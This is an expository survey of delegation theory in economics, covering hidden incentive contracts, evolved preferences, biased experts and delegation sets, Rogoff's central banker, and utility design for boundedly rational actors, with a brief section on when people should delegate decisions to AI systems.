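In the duopoly, the strategic advantage is hard to sustain with secret contracts because the owner is tempted to make the aggressive manager less aggressive without the rival knowing. A successful threat creates less of this temptation because nobody has to carry it out.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which two people bargain over $6. The proposer offers the responder either $1 or $5 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

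The responder can instead hire an agent for less than $4 in total. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing $1 or accepting $5. A weak contract rewards the agent for accepting either offer.

If the proposer expects a tough contract, it offers $5 and the agent accepts. The responder has no reason to secretly switch to a weak contract, because the agent would accept $5 under either one. Hidden delegation can therefore work. Katz's result still holds, because the responder's threat to refuse $1 was already part of a Nash equilibrium in the game without agents. The threat was not believable in that game, since a responder who received the low offer would have taken it, but hiring an agent makes it believable.

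There is also an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would offer an agent only $1. That offer earns the proposer $5 if the agent has a weak contract and nothing if the contract is tough, whereas a high offer earns $1 for certain. The equilibrium therefore requires the proposer to believe that any agent has at least a one-in-five chance of having a weak contract.

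Koçkesen and Ok consider this belief unreasonable. A responder who hired a weak agent would be paying for an outcome available for free, so a proposer who meets an agent should conclude that the contract is tough. This kind of inference, called forward induction, has formal difficulties, so they use a related restriction on beliefs to prove a more general result about games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Suppose such a game has a Nash equilibrium that is better for the delegating party than the ordinary outcome, and in which the other party always responds sensibly to what has happened. Then the delegating party will hire an agent if the cost is low enough, and will gain by it.

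The same logic could help the monopolist who hires a combative manager to keep an entrant out. If the threat works, the manager never has to fight, so the monopolist loses nothing by leaving the contract unchanged. An entrant who sees the monopolist pay for an outside manager may guess that the manager was hired to fight entry, even without seeing the contract.

The result assumes that principal and agent have the same information, so it holds in the complete-information models that began this subject. It also assumes that only one party can hire an agent and that nobody can revise the contract once play begins. The ban on revision matters because a responder offered $1 would want to tell the agent to accept it. When both parties can hire agents, the theory rules out far fewer outcomes. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) shows that any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original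 game can then arise, as long as each party gets more than it could guarantee itself.

### Preferences that evolve under observation

A similar problem arises when natural selection shapes the utility functions of individuals who compete with each other. Economists study it with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Individuals with different utility functions meet in pairs and play a game. Each maximises its own U, but the number of its offspring depends on V, and types with more offspring become more common.

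Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, found that when opponents can see preferences, in almost every game and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs away from V, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents respond. Selection therefore doesn't lead the population to maximise V, and this can remain true when opponents see preferences imperfectly.

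The strategic advantage disappears when preferences are hidden. Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that stable outcomes must then be Nash equilibria of the game whose payoffs are fitness. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that selection favours self-interested individuals when opponents meet at random and can't see each other's preferences.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) covers both observable and unobservable preferences in one model by giving each individual some probability of seeing its opponent's preferences.

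| Probability of seeing the opponent's preferences | What they found |
|---|---|
| 1 | A stable outcome must be efficient |
| Close to 1 | The same, for outcomes in pure strategies |
| Close to 0 | Stable pure-strategy outcomes must be Nash equilibria, but an inefficient strict equilibrium may be unstable |
| 0 | A stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium is stable |

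An equilibrium is strict if any player who departs from it alone does worse. Mutual defection in the first Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier is an example.

If preferences are hidden, a defector who joins a population of cooperators gets 6 while the others get 5, so defection spreads. Charitable newcomers can spread through a population of selfish defectors if preferences are visible, because they can cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. They get 5 from each other and 4 from the rest, while the defectors get 4 from everyone.

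The advantage can survive even if players rarely see each other's preferences. Suppose they both see them clearly in one meeting out of a hundred and not at all in the rest. Charitable newcomers can cooperate when they recognise each other and defect otherwise. They never do worse than the selfish players and occasionally do better.

By contrast, players may have no reason to act on frequent but noisy signals of a partner's utility function. Suppose that one player in a thousand is charitable, and that charitable players give a certain signal twice as often as selfish ones. A player who sees it should still put the chance of a charitable partner at only about 1 in 500. Cooperating with a selfish partner loses 4, while mutual cooperation gains only 1, so the signal isn't worth acting on. As in Bagwell's game, observers discount a signal that is probably a false alarm. Pardo (2017), in *A note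 on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proves that when signals are almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often the signals arrive.

Full observability can permit too many outcomes. Herold and Kuzmics consider preferences that can depend on the opponent's preferences, and an early version of their paper was subtitled "Almost anything is stable".

### When like meets like

Individuals may also care about more than their own payoff when nobody can see their preferences, provided that they tend to meet others of the same type. Alger and Weibull showed this in *Homo Moralis* (2013). They found that selection favours the utility function

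U(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x),

where x is the individual's own action, y is the opponent's action, and π is the payoff in fitness. The last term is what the individual would get if its opponent acted as it did. With k = 0 the individual is selfish, and with k = 1 it asks only what would happen if everyone acted alike.

The value of k that survives equals the degree of matching, σ, which is the probability that a member of a rare type meets its own type because of how pairs form. Suppose nearly everyone plays y and a few newcomers play x. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and an ordinary member of the population with probability 1 − σ. Its average fitness is therefore

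(1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x).

This is the same expression as U, with σ in place of k. If everyone already takes the action that maximises U with k = σ, newcomers who act differently can't do better.

The duopoly illustrates this if profit is treated as fitness. Each player's payoff is then (30 − its own output − the other's output) × its own output, and two players with the same k each settle on an output of 30/(3 + k). Selfish players produce 10 units and get 100 each. If σ is 1/3, the stable output is 9 units, and players get 108 each.

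A newcomer that produces 9 units in a population producing 10 gets 99 against the others and 108 against its own type. Its weighted average is 102, more than the 100 that the others get. A newcomer that produces 10 units in a population producing 9 gets 110 against the others and 100 against its own type. Its weighted average is about 106.7, less than the 108 that the others get.

Opponents don't respond to U here, so this reason for departing from self-interest does not involve commitment. It is closer to the argument that U should equal V. Selection acts on the average success of a type, which includes the effects its members have on each other, and U with k = σ represents exactly that. When pairs form at random, σ is zero and selection again favors self-interest.

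Individuals may also choose their partners, which makes the degree of matching depend on their preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds two classes of preferences that can succeed when they are visible. Both combine self-interest with concern for efficiency in a way that protects their holders from exploitation. Only one keeps its advantage when preferences are hidden. It combines concern for efficiency with parochialism, a kind of group selfishness that gives individuals more reason to seek out their own kind.

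### Experiments on commitment and delegation

Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction with students at Humboldt University in Berlin in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The game had the same structure as Bagwell's example, with payoffs between 0.80 and 6.40 German marks. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the report of their choice on the outside would be true. Followers saw only the report until they had made their own choice, and nobody met the same opponent twice.

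| Leaders who chose S | No errors | 1% errors | 10% errors, 5 rounds | 10% errors, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 11 |
| Last round | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction was fairly accurate at first when errors were common, but it failed once the players had gained experience. Followers in the games with errors played C after only 16 of 212 reports of S, whereas Bagwell predicted that they would ignore the reports and always play C. Leaders learned that followers trusted the reports, and committed themselves more often.

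The leaders' final choices were consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The followers' choices supported it less, and too few followers received a report of C to test the prediction for that report well. A simpler explanation is that followers treated the report as the move itself. If so, commitment keeps its value because people reason less elaborately than Bagwell's players. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that bounded rationality restores the value of commitment.

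These leaders committed to an action, whereas an owner commits to a manager's incentives and must rely on two other people to react to them. Huck, Müller and Normann tested this in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2004). Owners in a quantity-setting duopoly could reward their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. The theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did. Their choice was sensible, because managers facing a rival with a bonus didn't cut output as the theory predicts. Strategic delegation therefore requires the rival to respond to the incentives as predicted, as well as see them.

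Delegation can also change behaviour for other reasons. In Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation: An Experiment* (2001), proposers in an ultimatum game gained by making their offers through a delegate. Refusing such an offer hurts the delegate as well as the proposer, so some of the gain may come from responders' reluctance to punish a bystander.

### Learning what others want by watching them

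Rivals who can't read a contract may still work out a manager's aims from past decisions. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying "Theory of Mind"*, studied how well people do this. They first compared three ways of learning in theory. The number of examples a learner needs grows with the fourth power of the number of possible outcomes if the learner treats every game as new, and with the square if the learner remembers which of two outcomes an opponent chose. It grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes if the learner also assumes that the opponent's preferences are consistent, so that an opponent who prefers z to y and y to x also prefers z to x.

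In the experiment, 174 participants played 90 rounds with changing partners. Half moved first and half moved second. Each game used four outcomes drawn from a set of seven, and participants saw their own payoffs but not their partners'. After 30 rounds, the experimenters used only games in which first movers couldn't find the best choice with a simple rule, such as picking the side with the higher average payoff.

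First movers were about 9 percentage points more likely to make the best choice in an unfamiliar game if their own partners' past choices had directly revealed what they needed to know. If they had to infer it from several choices, the improvement was about 5 points and only marginally significant. They seemed to learn little from the choices of other people's partners, which they could also see.

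So people can infer preferences they can't see, but slowly and incompletely. The task was also easier in the experiment than it would be in a market, because all second movers had the same fixed preferences and little reason to hide them, since partners changed every round. A manager who knows that rivals are watching might behave aggressively for a while to mislead them.

### Evidence that would settle the question

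Changes in disclosure rules could show how much rivals know about managers' incentives. If a new rule reveals contracts that rivals couldn't previously see or infer, then under strategic delegation, owners should reward sales more in quantity-setting industries and less in price-setting ones. A general change in managers' pay would be unlikely to shift incentives in opposite directions in the two kinds of industry. If contracts don't change, rivals may already have known enough, or owners may not be using contracts strategically. Researchers would need data on rivals' output and prices to tell these explanations apart.

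They would also need to know whether owners can revise contracts privately. An experiment could test this by varying whether rivals see the contract and whether owners can change it afterwards. If rivals give way only when the contract is both visible and fixed, the strategic argument holds for the reason given.

For evolved preferences, the relevant measure is how much better people predict a stranger's choices after meeting the stranger than from knowing the population alone. The results of Dekel and colleagues and of Pardo mean that an average score wouldn't be enough, because being certain about a few people and ignorant about the rest can have different consequences from being slightly informed about everyone. The test should also include people who gain by deceiving the observer. If a visible sign of generosity brings better treatment, selection will favour people who show the sign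 without being generous. In 2001, Larry Samuelson argued that the indirect evolutionary approach could answer its critics only by explaining within the model why preferences are observable.

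## Whether an actor who knows more should still share the selector's aims

As long as nobody else reacts to U, the proof that U should equal V holds even if the actor knows more than the selector. A selector who can install any utility function should therefore install its own and leave the decision to the actor. But most people who delegate don't have that option. A chief executive, for example, picks a division head from candidates who already have their own aims, and after that can only decide how much freedom to allow.

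Bengt Holmström started the economic study of this problem in a 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation*. In these models, the selector can't pay the actor for choosing well. It can only specify a set of allowed actions, called the delegation set, from which the actor picks its favourite. The selector's loss depends mainly on the actor's bias, which is the distance between the actions the two prefer in the same state.

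### One decision made in five ways

Suppose a division needs a budget of θ million dollars, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Only the division head knows θ. If the budget is *a* million dollars, the chief executive's loss is (*a* − θ)² and the division head's is (*a* − θ − 0.2)², so the division head always wants $0.2 million more than the division needs. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses the same model with a general bias *b* in place of 0.2.

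A selector who knows the state θ sets a = θ and has zero loss, while one who has no information about it does best by choosing the average, 0.5, with an expected loss equal to the variance of θ, 1/12 (about 0.083).

The selector could also ask the actor for advice. Economists call advice "cheap talk" when giving it doesn't directly affect the adviser's payoff, binds nobody and can't be verified. If the selector believed whatever number it heard, the actor would add 0.2 to the true one. The selector would then start subtracting 0.2, the actor would add more, and the selector would soon learn nothing from the reports. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium the actor reports only which of several intervals contains the state.

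With a bias of 0.2, there can be at most two intervals, "low" and "high". Let x be the boundary between them. On hearing "low", the selector chooses the middle of the low interval, x/2, and on hearing "high" it chooses (1 + x)/2. An actor who sees a state of exactly x must be indifferent between the two reports, so its favourite action, x + 0.2, must lie halfway between those two choices:

x + 0.2 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.1.

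The selector therefore chooses 0.05 or 0.55. When the state is spread evenly over an interval of length L and the selector picks the middle, the expected loss is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the total expected loss over both intervals is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. The advice helps only a little, because nine times out of ten the selector learns only that the state is above 0.1.

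If the selector lets the actor decide freely, the action is always 0.2 too high and the loss is always 0.2², or 0.040.

The selector can do better still by capping the action. A cap of c binds in every state above c − 0.2, and the action in those states is c. The best cap is the average of the states in which it binds, so c = (c − 0.2 + 1)/2, which gives c = 0.8. In states below 0.6, the actor still overshoots by 0.2, which adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected loss. In states from 0.6 to 1, the action is the midpoint of that interval, which adds 0.4³/12 = 0.005, for a total of 0.029. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no other rule for turning the actor's reports into actions does better, even if it randomizes.

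The same calculations for other biases give these expected losses:

| Bias | Best one-shot cheap talk | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap of 1 − bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

If both parties had the same information, every row would be the same. If both knew the state, the selector would order a = θ and lose nothing. If neither knew it, the selector would order 0.5 and lose 0.083. The actor's bias would not affect the selector's loss in either case, provided the actor followed orders. Bias increases the loss when only the actor knows the state, because the selector must then give up some control to use what the actor knows.

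### Why delegating usually beats asking for advice

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a selector prefers delegating to asking for advice unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the selector's uncertainty. The budget example shows why. With N intervals, the expected loss from cheap talk is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

Under full delegation, the selector loses b² on average. With two or more intervals, the second term of the loss from advice is at least b² by itself, so delegation is always better than informative advice here. A small bias increases the loss from advice far more than the loss from delegation, because each interval has to be 4b longer than the one before it. With a bias of 0.01, the actor can distinguish only seven intervals, and the selector loses an average of 0.0033, compared with 0.0001 under delegation.

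Once the bias b exceeds 0.25, the actor's advice conveys nothing, so a selector that doesn't delegate must decide uninformed. Full delegation is still better until b reaches about 0.29, where the loss from delegating, b², equals the loss from deciding uninformed, 1/12. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the selector can gain nothing from the actor's knowledge once the bias is at least half the range of possible states. For example, if the selector already knew that the state lay between 0.4 and 0.6, its loss from deciding alone would be only 0.003, and an actor with a bias of 0.2 would be no use to it, however tightly it restricted the actor's choices.

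Delegation works only if the selector keeps its word. An actor who chooses 0.5 reveals that the state is 0.3, and the selector would then like to change the action to 0.3. If the actor expects to be overruled, its choice is only advice, and it has the same reasons to exaggerate. Goltsman and colleagues compare an arbitrator, whose decision binds the selector, with a mediator, who can only recommend. A mediator can improve on direct talk by adding noise to the actor's reports. With a bias of 0.2, the best mediator lowers the loss from 0.061 to 0.053, which is still worse than full delegation. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) allows the selector's power to commit to take any value and shows that the best arrangement depends on it.

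Delegation has no such advantage when there are only two possible actions. In *Accept or reject*, an uninformed principal must approve or refuse a project, and informative advice leads to the same outcome as handing over the decision. A biased adviser recommends some bad projects as well as good ones, and the principal follows the advice as long as the recommended projects are worthwhile on average. Exaggeration does less harm here because the adviser can't recommend anything beyond acceptance.

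### Which actions to allow

A cap isn't always the best way to restrain an actor who always wants too much, though it is a natural one. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) characterise the best delegation set in general and show that it is a single interval when the parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. How much alignment is sufficient depends on how likely each state is.

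*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with two states. The selector's ideal action is 0.4 in one and 0.9 in the other, and the actor wants 0.1 more in each. If the selector allows only 0.4 and 0.9, the actor picks the selector's ideal action in both states, and the selector loses nothing. Under the best cap, 0.9, the actor can choose 0.5 in the low state, and the selector loses 0.005 on average. Removing the actions between 0.4 and 0.9 makes a small exaggeration impossible, and a large one would leave the actor worse off.

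A selector who doesn't know how likely the states are might instead try to limit its loss in the worst state. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, show that no fixed rule then does better than full delegation for biases up to 0.5, but that random rules can. With a bias of 0.5, the worst-case loss under full delegation is 0.25. If the selector fixes the action at 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the actor choose anything from 0.5 to 1, the expected loss is at most 0.19 in any state. The best random rule lowers this to 0.17. With a bias of 0.2, randomizing only reduces the worst-case loss from 0.040 to 0.039.

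These results assume that the actor's favourite action rises with the state. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers actors who want the same thing in every state, such as a department that always wants the largest possible budget. Such an actor picks the same point from a given interval whatever the state, so the selector gains nothing from the actor's expertise.

It also matters whether the selector can check the result. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, describe a case in which it can't. Each of ten options has a one-in-ten chance of being worth about 1 and is otherwise worthless. The actor can see which are valuable, but its biases are so strong that it always takes the same favourite from any menu, so the selector gets 0.1 on average. The selector would get 0.65 if it could see the values itself. It would get the same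 if it could inspect the actor's proposal and refuse worthless options, because the actor would then have to propose a valuable one whenever there was one. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, prove a general result of this kind. By accepting only proposals above a suitable threshold, a selector can get at least half of what it would have got by doing the search itself, however misaligned the actor is.

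### The ally principle

In the budget example, the selector's loss from delegating rises steadily with the actor's bias, with or without a cap (up to a bias of 0.5, where delegating with a cap becomes useless). A selector choosing among equally well-informed actors should therefore pick the one with the smallest bias, as the ally principle says. Simpkins (2022), in *Essays on Delegation and Voter Preferences*, calls the principle the main result of almost every model of delegation. Crawford and Sobel found a similar pattern for advice, where the selector does better when preferences are more alike, provided the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium.

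Another version of the principle says that closer allies should get more freedom. The best cap, 1 − b, has this property, and so does the rule in *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020). In that paper, an agent knows what each of two projects is worth to itself and to the principal, and the principal sets a minimum standard for the projects the agent may choose between. If the two parties' payoffs are uncorrelated, the best standard is an average project. With a correlation of 0.5, the best standard is a third of a standard deviation below average, and it keeps falling as the correlation approaches 1.

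Both versions compare actors who know the same things. If the actors differ in what they know, a biased actor who knows more can be a better choice than an unbiased one who knows less. In the budget example, an actor with no bias and no information gives the selector a loss of 0.083, more than twice the loss from an informed actor with a bias of 0.2.

### The central banker who cares too much about inflation

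Simpkins notes that the ally principle can fail when a commitment isn't credible. Rogoff's central banker is the best-known case. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are set, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises output, so a banker who shares society's wish for more output is tempted to cause inflation. Wage-setters foresee this and ask for higher wages, so society ends up with high inflation and no extra output.

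A simplified version of the model shows how far the banker should differ from society. Output, measured from its normal level, equals inflation minus expected inflation, plus a random shock that averages zero. Society wants output to be 1 above normal, and its loss is (output − 1)² + inflation². The banker's loss is (output − 1)² + w × inflation², where w is the weight on inflation. Wage-setters know w but must form their expectations before the shock. The banker chooses inflation after seeing the shock.

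Setting the banker's marginal loss to zero gives

inflation = 1/w − shock/(1 + w).

The first term is the inflation that everyone expects and nobody benefits from. The second is the banker's response to the shock, which society does want. If the shocks have variance v, society's expected loss is

1 + 1/w² + v(w² + 1)/(1 + w)².

Without shocks (v = 0), the loss keeps falling as w, the banker's weight on inflation, rises, so society should appoint a banker who cares only about inflation. With v = 1, a banker who shares society's weight of 1 produces a loss of 2.5, while one who cares only about inflation never responds to shocks and produces a loss of 2. The loss is lowest, at 1.73, when the banker's weight is about 3.2.

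As with the monopolist's combative manager, a banker who fully shares society's aims is the wrong choice because other people react to the banker's aims. But society also relies on the banker, who knows the shock, to respond to events that nobody foresaw when wages were set, so it wants a banker whose aims are not too far from its own.

### Experts who still have to do the research

The actor in the budget example starts out informed, but many real experts have to gather information, and how hard they try depends on what they expect to gain. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A busy principal who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, so a well-informed subordinate can have real authority without formal authority.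 If the principal often has the information to overrule the subordinate, the subordinate gains less from research and does less of it.

Suppose that half the time the selector finds out which project is best for it, and that there is a 60 per cent chance that the same project is best for both parties. Each party values its own best project at 1, and a project that is best only for the other party at 0. The actor can find out which project is best for it, but doing so lowers its own payoff by 0.55.

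If the selector makes the final decision, the actor's research matters only when the selector is uninformed. The research is then worth 0.5 to the actor, which is less than its cost, so the actor does none and the selector gets 0.5 on average. If the actor makes the final decision, it gets 1 by doing research. Without research, it would follow the selector's suggestion, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it. The gain of 0.7 exceeds the cost, so the actor does the research and picks its own favourite, and the selector gets 0.6 on average.

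Suppose the two parties always agree about which project is best. Even with the final say, the actor would gain only 0.5 from research, because the selector's suggestion would suit it perfectly half the time. It would leave the work to the selector, who would get 0.5. With these numbers, the selector does best with an actor who agrees with it slightly less than 90 per cent of the time.

Disagreement can also motivate an adviser who has no authority. In a 2009 model by Che and Kartik, which Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) describe in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, the adviser does research to persuade the decision-maker. Squared losses show why this could work. Suppose the adviser's best guess differs from the decision-maker's by d, and the adviser's uncertainty about the state has variance v. Without evidence, the adviser expects a loss of v + d², because the decision-maker will act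 on a guess the adviser considers wrong. Evidence that revealed the state would remove the whole loss, so it is worth d² more to this adviser than to one who already agreed with the decision-maker. Ilinov and colleagues point out that effort in Che and Kartik's model only changes the chance of learning the truth. An adviser who could choose what to investigate might respond to disagreement by looking for different evidence instead of more.

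Ilinov and colleagues find a separate reason to prefer an expert who disagrees. Suppose a president is 80 per cent sure that policy R is better than policy L. The right policy is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An expert can find out which is right, but the research lowers the expert's own payoff by 0.3. An expert who agrees with the president already expects 0.8 from choosing R, so research would add only 0.2. This expert picks R without doing the research, and the president expects 0.8. An expert who considers both policies equally likely to be right expects research to add 0.5, so this expert does it and always picks the right policy.

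In their full model, the expert chooses what to research and how much to learn, and the effort required is proportional to how much the research reduces uncertainty. An undecided expert is then not ideal, because they neglect the possibility the president thinks more likely. When there are two policies, the best expert for the president is one whose odds are the square root of the president's, so a president who puts the odds on R at 4 to 1 should want an expert who puts them at 2 to 1. If research takes enough effort that experts stop once they are 90 per cent sure, this expert picks the right policy 92 per cent of the time by the president's estimate, compared with 90 per cent for an expert who shares the president's odds.

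This benefit depends on the president ignoring the effort the research takes. If the president counted that effort too, the like-minded expert would do exactly the right amount of research. The "aligned" expert therefore differs from the president in wanting to save effort, and the difference in beliefs partly makes up for this. A selector who could write the expert's utility function would do better to remove the dislike of effort and leave the beliefs alone.

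Restricting an agent's options can also encourage it to do research. Ball and Gao (2023) study an agent who must spend resources to acquire information. The principal can ban the safe choice that the agent would make if it knew nothing, which makes staying uninformed worse for the agent. Ilinov and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of the paper, report that some difference in preferences helps the principal, because the agent's safe choice then differs from the principal's, so the principal loses less by banning it.

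The choice between advice and delegation can also change when the expert chooses what to learn. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert can learn about their own ideal action and the decision-maker's. An expert who has been given the decision learns only about their own. An expert who must persuade the decision-maker knows that self-serving advice will be discounted, and in some cases learns things equally useful to both. In those cases advice is better than delegation, the reverse of Dessein's result.

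### Whom people choose

People also hand over decisions out of consideration, as when one of a couple lets the other pick the restaurant. In Simpkins's model, a considerate person is more willing to delegate to someone with different tastes. The restaurants are already known, and the only uncertainty is about what the other person wants. By delegating, the first person signals that they don't mind much, which leaves the other free to choose. The ally principle therefore applies only when people delegate for expertise.

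The theory is more developed than the evidence on whether people follow the principle. Ilinov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kennedy as evidence that principals consider conflicts of interest when selecting an expert. They also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that biased preferences may explain some of managers' poor hiring decisions. The Hoffman study supports the assumption that bias is harmful, but not the claim that selectors avoid it.

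A laboratory experiment in Simpkins's dissertation comes closer. Participants elected a leader to manage shared money. More competent leaders made the money grow faster, but any leader could keep some of it. Before voting, participants saw how competent each candidate was and how the candidate had behaved in a game of trust. Candidates who meant to take the money had a reason to behave well in that game, and in some conditions voters responded by giving more weight to competence. They still gave candidates who behaved well some benefit of the doubt. So people care about a delegate's aims, but rely on them less when they are easy to fake. The experiment tests the choice between honesty and competence, and doesn't isolate the choice between an ally and an equally competent opponent.

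### When the actor has the right aims and different beliefs

An actor can share V exactly and still make choices the selector would regret, because the two parties interpret the evidence differently. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should hand decisions to an AI system in this situation. They start with a theorem from Dorst and colleagues (2021). A selector should welcome delegation in every possible decision if and only if it totally trusts the actor. Total trust means that for every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

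E[X | the actor expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the selector's own expectation. In words, if the selector learned only that the actor expected at least t, the selector would expect at least t too.

No weaker condition is enough. Suppose the condition fails for some X and t, and the actor can choose between X and a certain payment of t. The actor takes X when it expects X to be worth at least t, but in those cases the selector expects X to be worth less than t and would prefer the certain payment.

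Overconfidence is enough to rule out total trust. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the actor is always 90 per cent confident about which one holds but is right only 70 per cent of the time. The selector should delegate a choice between a bet that pays 1 if the first state holds and a bet that pays 1 if the second does, since the actor would win 0.7 on average and the selector would win 0.5. But the selector should decide for itself if the choice is between the first bet and a certain 0.8. The actor would take the bet whenever it favoured the first state, and would then earn 0.7 on average instead of 0.8.

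Underconfidence can be harmless. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the selector thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. The actor's forecast will be 60 per cent if it is going to rain and 40 per cent if it isn't, and the selector knows this. Someone will offer a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the actor accepts exactly when it will rain, which is ideal. At any other price, the actor does what the selector would have done alone. Delegation can therefore only help, although the selector would often disagree with the actor after hearing its forecast. At a price of 0.9, for example, the actor turns down the bet even when the selector can infer from its 60 per cent forecast that rain is certain.

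That disagreement matters once the range of decisions is wider. Suppose the bet at 0.9 is cancelled unless the actor's forecast is 60 per cent. The selector should accept the bet, because it will either win 0.1 or have the bet cancelled, but the actor would refuse. Herrmann and colleagues prove a theorem for cases where decisions can depend on the actor's state of mind in this way and the actor is certain what it believes and wants. In these cases, the selector can welcome delegation in every decision only if learning the actor's beliefs and values would lead the selector to adopt the actor's preferences. The theorem also covers actors whose utility function differs from V, and it leaves very little room for such differences.

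Few selectors need to delegate every possible decision. For a given kind of decision, it is enough that the actor does better on average than the selector would, over the cases likely to arise. The division head with a bias of 0.2 meets this weaker standard when budgets range from 0 to 1 but fails it when they range from 0.4 to 0.6. Herrmann and colleagues add that the actor may face different cases from those the selector would. An AI system may have options that a person lacks, which can make a somewhat misaligned system worth using, but it may also get into situations that the person never would. Even a selector who trusts the actor's judgement completely could have a good reason to keep it out of those situations.

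## Whether shared information is enough when the actor's abilities are limited

The proof that U should equal V assumes that the actor can always find the best action and take it. An actor without that ability can know everything the selector knows, want exactly what the selector wants, and still choose badly, just as the weaker of two chess players usually loses even though both see the same board and know the same rules. A different U can then improve the actor's choices, even if nobody else reacts to U and both parties know what every action leads to.

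### A bounded scale and small differences

Suppose an actor chooses an output between 0 and 100. The selector wants as much output as possible, and both parties know exactly what each action yields. The actor's utility is always between 0 and 1, and the actor doesn't notice utility differences of 0.1 or less.

The obvious choice of U is V rescaled to fit, so that an output of 50 has a utility of 0.50 and an output of 52 has 0.52. The actor can't notice a difference that small. If 52 is the best output available, any output from 42 up seems just as good, and an actor who picks at random from that range gets 47 on average.

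Now suppose U is 0 for outputs up to 45, rises steadily to 1 at 55, and stays at 1 after that. The difference in utility between outputs of 50 and 52 is 0.2, which the actor notices. Only outputs from 51 to 52 seem as good as the best one, so the actor's output averages 51.5.

For an actor with perfect discrimination, any strictly increasing transformation of V works as well as V when outcomes are certain. Here the linear function does worse than a steep one that isn't strictly increasing. But the steep function works only if it rises in the right place. If the available outputs ran from 60 to 80, all of them would have a utility of 1, and the actor would choose at random and get 70 on average. The actor would average 75 with the linear function and 79.5 with a function that rose between 75 and 85.

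Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, use two limits on the actor's abilities to explain human happiness. The actor is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit who knows how its actions affect the expected harvest, though the actual harvest also depends on luck. In the model, nature's goal is the largest expected harvest. Nature can give the actor only a limited range of happiness, because a brain has a finite number of neurons. The actor also can't rank two actions if their expected happiness is too similar.

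Neither limit would matter without the other. If the actor noticed every difference, any happiness function that rose somewhere and never fell as the harvest grew would lead it to the best action. If happiness had no bounds, nature could magnify it until the actor noticed almost any difference. With both limits, Rayo and Becker prove that the best function is a single step, which gives full happiness if the harvest reaches a benchmark and none otherwise.

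The proof compares the best action with a slightly worse one. To make their expected happiness differ as much as possible, Nature should assign a happiness of 1 to every harvest that is more likely under the best action and 0 to every harvest that is more likely under the worse one. Under the paper's assumptions about luck, a single benchmark separates these two groups of harvests, and it lies between the two actions' average harvests. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks, the benchmark approaches the best average harvest the actor can achieve.

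Luck makes the step less crude. Suppose it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, and the benchmark is 51. An action that yields 52 on average reaches the benchmark 58 per cent of the time, and one that yields 50 on average reaches it 42 per cent of the time. The gap in expected happiness is 0.16, enough for the actor to notice. The capped reward that Wang and colleagues derived for language models has the same shape for a related reason, because the reward has a limit and the model doesn't fully maximise it.

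### Happiness that follows expectations

Because happiness has to rise most steeply around the outcomes the actor is choosing between, the benchmark should move when the actor's prospects change. Rayo and Becker let it depend on anything that helps to predict the harvest. If conditions drift at random from one day to the next, yesterday's harvest is the best guide to today's, so the actor should be happy only if today's harvest is larger than yesterday's. If everyone faces the same weather, the neighbours' average harvest shows how good the weather was, so the actor should be happy only if its own harvest is at least as large as that average. Both benchmarks are consistent with how people get used to what they have and compare themselves with others.

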